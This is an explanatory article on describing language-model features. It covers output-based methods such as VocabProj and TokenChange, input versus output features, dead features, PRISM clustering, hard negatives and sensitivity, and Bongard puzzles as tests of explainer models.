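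Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe the output directly. The first, VocabProj, uses the last step of a language model, which multiplies the internal state by a matrix W to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. VocabProj applies the same step to the feature's own direction v:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is a rescaling step in the model. The tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest scores in w are the ones the feature promotes and suppresses most, and an explainer writes a description from the two lists. The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random texts with the feature fixed at a high activation, then lists the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most. Neither method requires searching a corpus for activating examples.

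The researchers tested each description against both the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the model under study continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplified either the described feature or one of two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

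The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test and the output test. MaxAct is the usual positive-only explanation.

| Method | Gemma 2 2b, SAE on internal state | Gemma 2 2b, SAE on feed-forward layers | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on internal state | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
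| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three in one prompt | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

For the feed-forward layers of Gemma, the usual descriptions did no better than guessing on the output test (35.1%, with a margin of about two points), so a reader would learn almost nothing from them about how the features affect the model's text. The output-based descriptions did slightly better on these layers, and clearly better on Gemma's internal state and on the Llama neurons.

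Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the output-based methods do best on the output test for all models and feature types. Their results for the SAE on Llama's internal state don't support this, since MaxAct (71.8) beat VocabProj (64.2) and nearly matched TokenChange (72.0). For those features, a description of the input apparently gives enough information about the output.

Putting all three kinds of evidence in one prompt also raised the input score, by ten points on Gemma's internal state. Some of this gain may come from longer descriptions, which the researchers suggest give the sentence writer more chances to include a token that activates the feature. A description that is too broad can also pass the input test easily, because the neutral sentences are unrelated to the description.

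They then compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output-based description was more general. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Agreement is probably lower among ordinary features, since these were chosen for passing both tests.

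### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure how often one feature has both roles. They take the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, as VocabProj does, and compute two scores from this list. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked token on the list becomes.

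One feature in layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model promotes "hair" and its variants. Its output score is 0.808, so amplifying it gives one of these tokens a probability of roughly 81%. Its input score is 0 because none of its strongest activations are on these tokens. With moderate amplification, the model continued "She saw" with a description of a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. A feature in layer 8 instead activates on "primary" (input score 0.822) and has an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

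The hair feature could have a describable input even though its input score is 0. It may activate on words that tend to come before "hair", and a contrastive prompt might help identify them. But a label such as "descriptions of a person's appearance" would leave out the feature's effect, which is to make the model write "hair".

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and found that few have both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores tend to be high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third. In between, both are low. Parkhamchuk and Payne's 50 features came from layer 20 of 26, in the last third, which may be why seven of their descriptions failed by describing the inputs of features that are about the output.

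This matters most to people who want to steer a model. Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores and report results on AxBench, a steering benchmark, two to three times as high as those published earlier. The filter gave smaller but still useful gains over their own unfiltered run, raising the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9b and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

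The output score takes one run of the model per feature, so a pipeline could compute it before writing any descriptions. The pipeline could then use contrast for features with a clear input pattern and lists of promoted tokens for the rest. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that output-based descriptions are noisy to evaluate, sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and poorly suited to features that are hard to express in tokens, such as one that tracks position in a text.

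### Features with no activating examples

Contrastive explanation requires at least a few activating examples, and some features, called dead features, have none. In some SAEs for Gemma 2, up to 29% of the features did not activate on any text in the dataset that Neuronpedia used.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features and tried to activate them with texts based on their output. Gemini wrote 150 sentences per feature from the output-based descriptions, and a script made another 1,450 sequences by randomly combining the promoted and suppressed tokens. Of the features on the model's internal state, 62% were activated by at least one of these texts, compared with only 9% of those on the feed-forward layers.

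Of the revived features, 73% activated on a single token placed after the marker that begins every text. Gemini's sentences revived only 12%. An isolated token is very unlike ordinary text, so it makes a poor positive example for a contrastive prompt. An explainer that writes its own tests can still start from the token, putting it into sentences and checking which ones keep the feature active.

### Features with several unrelated triggers

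A single contrast between all the positives and all the negatives can fail for a unit with several triggers, because there may be no single difference between the two sets. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) first sort the positives into groups, then describe each group separately.

For each feature, PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the feature's activations. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides the excerpts into five groups based on their embeddings. For each group, Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the 20 highest-activating excerpts, with the most active tokens in brackets, and summarises what they share. Earlier researchers had called one neuron possibly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept, but PRISM's five descriptions of it are very different.

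To score a description, the researchers have a language model write ten texts that match it, then compare the unit's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Units | Best method with one description | PRISM, average of its five descriptions | PRISM, best of its five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
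| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| SAE features for GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE features for Gemma 2 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues' claim that PRISM is more accurate rests on the last column. But choosing the best of five descriptions raises the score even when the descriptions are unrelated to the neuron. With ten texts against 1,000, the AUROC of an unrelated description has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five independent ones would average about 0.61. Scores are far above this for neurons in GPT-2 XL and somewhat above it for those in Llama, so clustering probably finds real triggers in both models.

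The average is stricter, because if a neuron has five triggers, all five of its descriptions should activate it. On this measure, PRISM is level with the best single description for GPT-2 XL and worse everywhere else. Neither column measures whether the five descriptions together cover everything that activates the unit.

The fixed number of groups causes some of the problems. A Gemma feature for "time" gets five descriptions that all mention time and differ only in context. In the researchers' tests, using more groups improved the best description but made the average one worse, because the clustering split coherent patterns. They measure how similar the five descriptions are, and high similarity suggests that one would be enough. These similarity scores mostly agreed with human ratings for eight features.

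### Choosing negatives for each trigger

PRISM shows the explainer only activating excerpts, so each description can be too broad. Adding contrast would require choosing separate negatives for each group of excerpts.

If a pipeline searches for the five inactive texts most similar to any positive example of the imaginary neuron that activates on month names and on knitting terms, all five may be announcements without a month. The explainer then has no evidence of whether the neuron responds to knitting terms or to crafts in general. Searching separately for each group would find such announcements for the month group and texts about sewing or crochet for the knitting group.

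The pipeline must still check each negative against the whole neuron. The knitting term in "Purl two rows before the concert" activates the neuron, so the sentence can't serve as a negative for the month group even though it contains no month. Excerpts from the knitting group can't serve as negatives for the month group either. They would help the explainer tell the two groups apart, but they wouldn't help it choose "months" over a broader label such as "dates" or "events", which separates the groups equally well.

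Clustering by meaning can also split positives that belong together. The feature for months in event announcements has one trigger, but k-means might put concerts, lectures and fairs into separate groups. The closest negatives for the concert group would be concert announcements without a month, so the literal difference would again be "months", and the description would omit the event because of over-projection. With five groups, the same mistake would appear in five descriptions. Comparing the groups' descriptions before adding negatives, and merging groups whose descriptions are nearly the same, would avoid some of this. Kopf and colleagues did not test negatives, so we don't know how much negatives would improve PRISM's descriptions.

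### Features that miss inputs they should match

Some hard negatives fit the feature's concept, but the feature fails to activate on them. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples, and they measure it without writing a description of the feature.

A feature's sensitivity can be measured by showing GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate the feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and having the model write ten similar ones. The sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. One experiment started with 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2b and kept the 2,061 that activated often enough and still responded to shortened texts. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, but 82 of those (6%) had a sensitivity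 of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini does not explain the misses. Annotators who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

A search for hard negatives makes this problem larger than the six percent figure implies, because the inactive texts closest to the positives are those that fit the concept. Suppose 1,000 passages in a corpus of a million fit the feature's concept, and the feature has a sensitivity of 0.9, so it stays inactive on 100 of them. A search for the five inactive passages most similar to the positives could return only passages from these 100. Five random inactive passages would include one of them only about 0.05% of the time.

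A sensitivity of 0.9 is close to the averages that Tian and colleagues report, which are 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million. In practice, an embedding search is less exact than in this example, and some results will share the topic but not the concept. Even so, false negatives could be common among hard negatives for features that work quite well.

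The effect of hard negatives on the explainer depends on why the feature is inactive on them. Suppose a feature responds to watermelons, and its five hard negatives happen to be watermelon recipes, while its activating examples are about watermelon prices and eating contests. An explainer asked for the difference can't answer "watermelons", because both sets mention them, so it may answer "watermelons in news stories". The restriction to news stories is spurious if the feature also activates on most other watermelon recipes.

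Other misses are systematic. Chanin and colleagues described a pattern called absorption, in which a general feature stays off wherever a more specific one activates. A feature for mathematics might stay off on algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature, and the sparsity penalty discourages using both. Algebra texts would then be the closest negatives, and an explainer that answers "mathematics other than algebra" would be right about when the feature activates. An explainer shown only activating examples would probably answer "mathematics", which is wrong about every algebra text. Contrast therefore helps as long as the reader wants to know what the feature does, rather than which concept it was supposed to represent.

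Tian and colleagues did not test contrastive prompts, so these effects on the explainer are an inference from how the features behave. Their measurement suggests that a pipeline could check sensitivity first and, for features that score low, use random or moderately similar negatives instead of the closest ones. It could also generate several descriptions from different sets of negatives. A detail that appears with only one set, such as the news stories, is probably an accident of that set, while a systematic gap such as algebra should recur.

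### Bongard problems as a test of the explainer

Even with a suitable feature and correct negatives, the explainer still has to infer the rule. Bongard problems test this skill in almost the same form as a contrastive prompt. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published them in his book *Pattern Recognition* around 1970. Each problem has six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver must state a rule that separates them, such as that only the drawings on the left have smooth outlines.

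In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) gave two vision-language models 99 of the original Bongard puzzles. GPT-4o solved 24 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44. In an earlier experiment, people solved 47 on average, and the five best solvers averaged 63. Both models were well behind the newest ones by the time the paper appeared, so their scores are better evidence about the explainers in older studies than about current models.

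Some of the errors are in perception rather than reasoning. In a second task, each model received the correct rule and five labelled drawings from each side, then classified the remaining pair. Claude's accuracy was 83.5% and GPT-4o's was 77.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude did best on rules about size (97%) and worst on spatial rules (74%). An explainer that misreads pictures this often will sometimes reject a correct description because a negative example seems to contradict it.

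Other errors occur because the model does not generate the correct rule at all. In one puzzle, the drawings in one set have a triangle on the concave side of an arc. The models did reasonably well on separate puzzles about triangles and about concave shapes, but they did not generate a rule that combined the two. Explaining features such as months in event announcements requires the same kind of combination.

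The puzzles are in some ways harder than most labelling, because their concepts are abstract shapes that people rarely need to name, whereas many features respond to ordinary things such as cartons. They are easier in that each has a designed solution and no mislabelled drawings, neither of which is guaranteed for a neuron.

### Whether explainers use the negatives

A model can answer a contrastive prompt by describing the positives and ignoring the negatives. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, show an example with photographs. The correct rule was that a picture contains both candles and a birthday cake. A vision-language model answered that the positives contain candles, although one of the negatives also has candles, which rules that answer out.

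They also measured how well several open models learn such rules. Each model saw six to ten labelled images per side and then classified new ones. InternVL3-8B averaged 57.4% over five collections, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It scored about 60% on two collections of photographs modelled on Bongard problems and 47% on a third. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) uses one of the same collections and gives a typical rule from it, a person performing a jump on a motorcycle.<br>

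InternVL3-8B belongs to one of the two model families that Bouanani and colleagues used as explainers, and contrast improved the labels of five of their six models. The two results are compatible because a label can become more specific, and correlate better with a unit's activation, without being the exact rule that a test on new images requires. In the experiments by Bouanani and colleagues and those by Meissen and colleagues, the negatives changed the quality of the labels, sometimes for the worse, so the explainers cannot have ignored them completely. The candle example suggests that explainers use a general impression of the negatives but do not check their answer against each one.

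The opposite error is to describe the negatives. Bongard problems make this error likely because the second side often has a concept of its own, such as quadrilaterals when the first side shows triangles. Negatives that all activate one neighbouring feature would also make it likely, while random negatives rarely have a notable property in common.

Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides of each puzzle and found that accuracy barely changed, at 83.8% for Claude and 77.1% for GPT-4o. They did this for the classification task, in which the model is given the rule, so a model could pass and still name the wrong side when it has to find the rule itself. They meant the swap to test whether the models had memorised the puzzles, but it is a weak test, because a model that has memorised "triangles versus quadrilaterals" can answer in either direction.

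A similar swap would work better on a contrastive prompt for a unit. The researcher would give the explainer the same two sets twice, with the labels reversed the second time. If it answers "cat" both times for the carton neuron, it is describing the pictures and ignoring the labels. If an explainer describes the negatives instead, its description would fit more inactive inputs than active ones and score below 50% on a detection test with similar negatives. Averages hide such features, so researchers would have to count them separately.

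### Checking each description against the examples

A pipeline can check answers that explainers fail to check themselves, and both studies found that this helps. Wüst and colleagues use the vision-language model only to list the objects, properties and actions in the pictures. A program then searches for the combination of these, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that classifies the most labelled images correctly. With six images on each side, "candles" classifies 11 of the 12 correctly and "candles and a birthday cake" classifies all of them correctly, so the program chooses the second rule. This method raised the average for InternVL3-8B from 57.4% to 70.9%.

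The search also uses the negatives to decide which items to try first. The weight of an item is proportional to

(n₊ / N₊) × n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives that contain it, and N₊ is the number of all positives. With six of each, an object in every positive and one negative gets 0.86, and an object in all 12 images gets 0.5. Something that the two sets share therefore becomes less likely to appear in the rule but remains available, whereas FALCON would delete it.

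Langenfeld and colleagues had the model propose 12 rules for each puzzle and then test them. For each rule, the model wrote short programs to classify the drawings, and an optimiser adjusted their numerical thresholds, such as how long a shape must be to count as elongated. If no program classified at least 90% of the labelled drawings correctly, the model judged the drawings directly. With this method, Claude solved 51 puzzles, up from 44, and GPT-4o solved 31, up from 24. Some of this gain may come from having 12 attempts instead of one, and with 99 puzzles a difference of seven could be partly luck.

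The same idea is easy to apply to text features. The explainer would propose several descriptions, a scorer would apply each one to every positive and negative example in the prompt, and the pipeline would keep the description with the fewest errors. This requires a few more model calls and catches answers like "candles".

Contrast can't correct for poorly chosen negatives. If all the negatives for the month feature are event announcements, "months" fits every example as well as the full description does. The search used by Wüst and colleagues would then choose the more probable rule, which is usually the shorter one. False negatives are worse, because a pipeline that requires a description to fit every example will choose "watermelons in news stories" over the correct description. For features with low sensitivity, the check should tolerate a few errors on the negatives.
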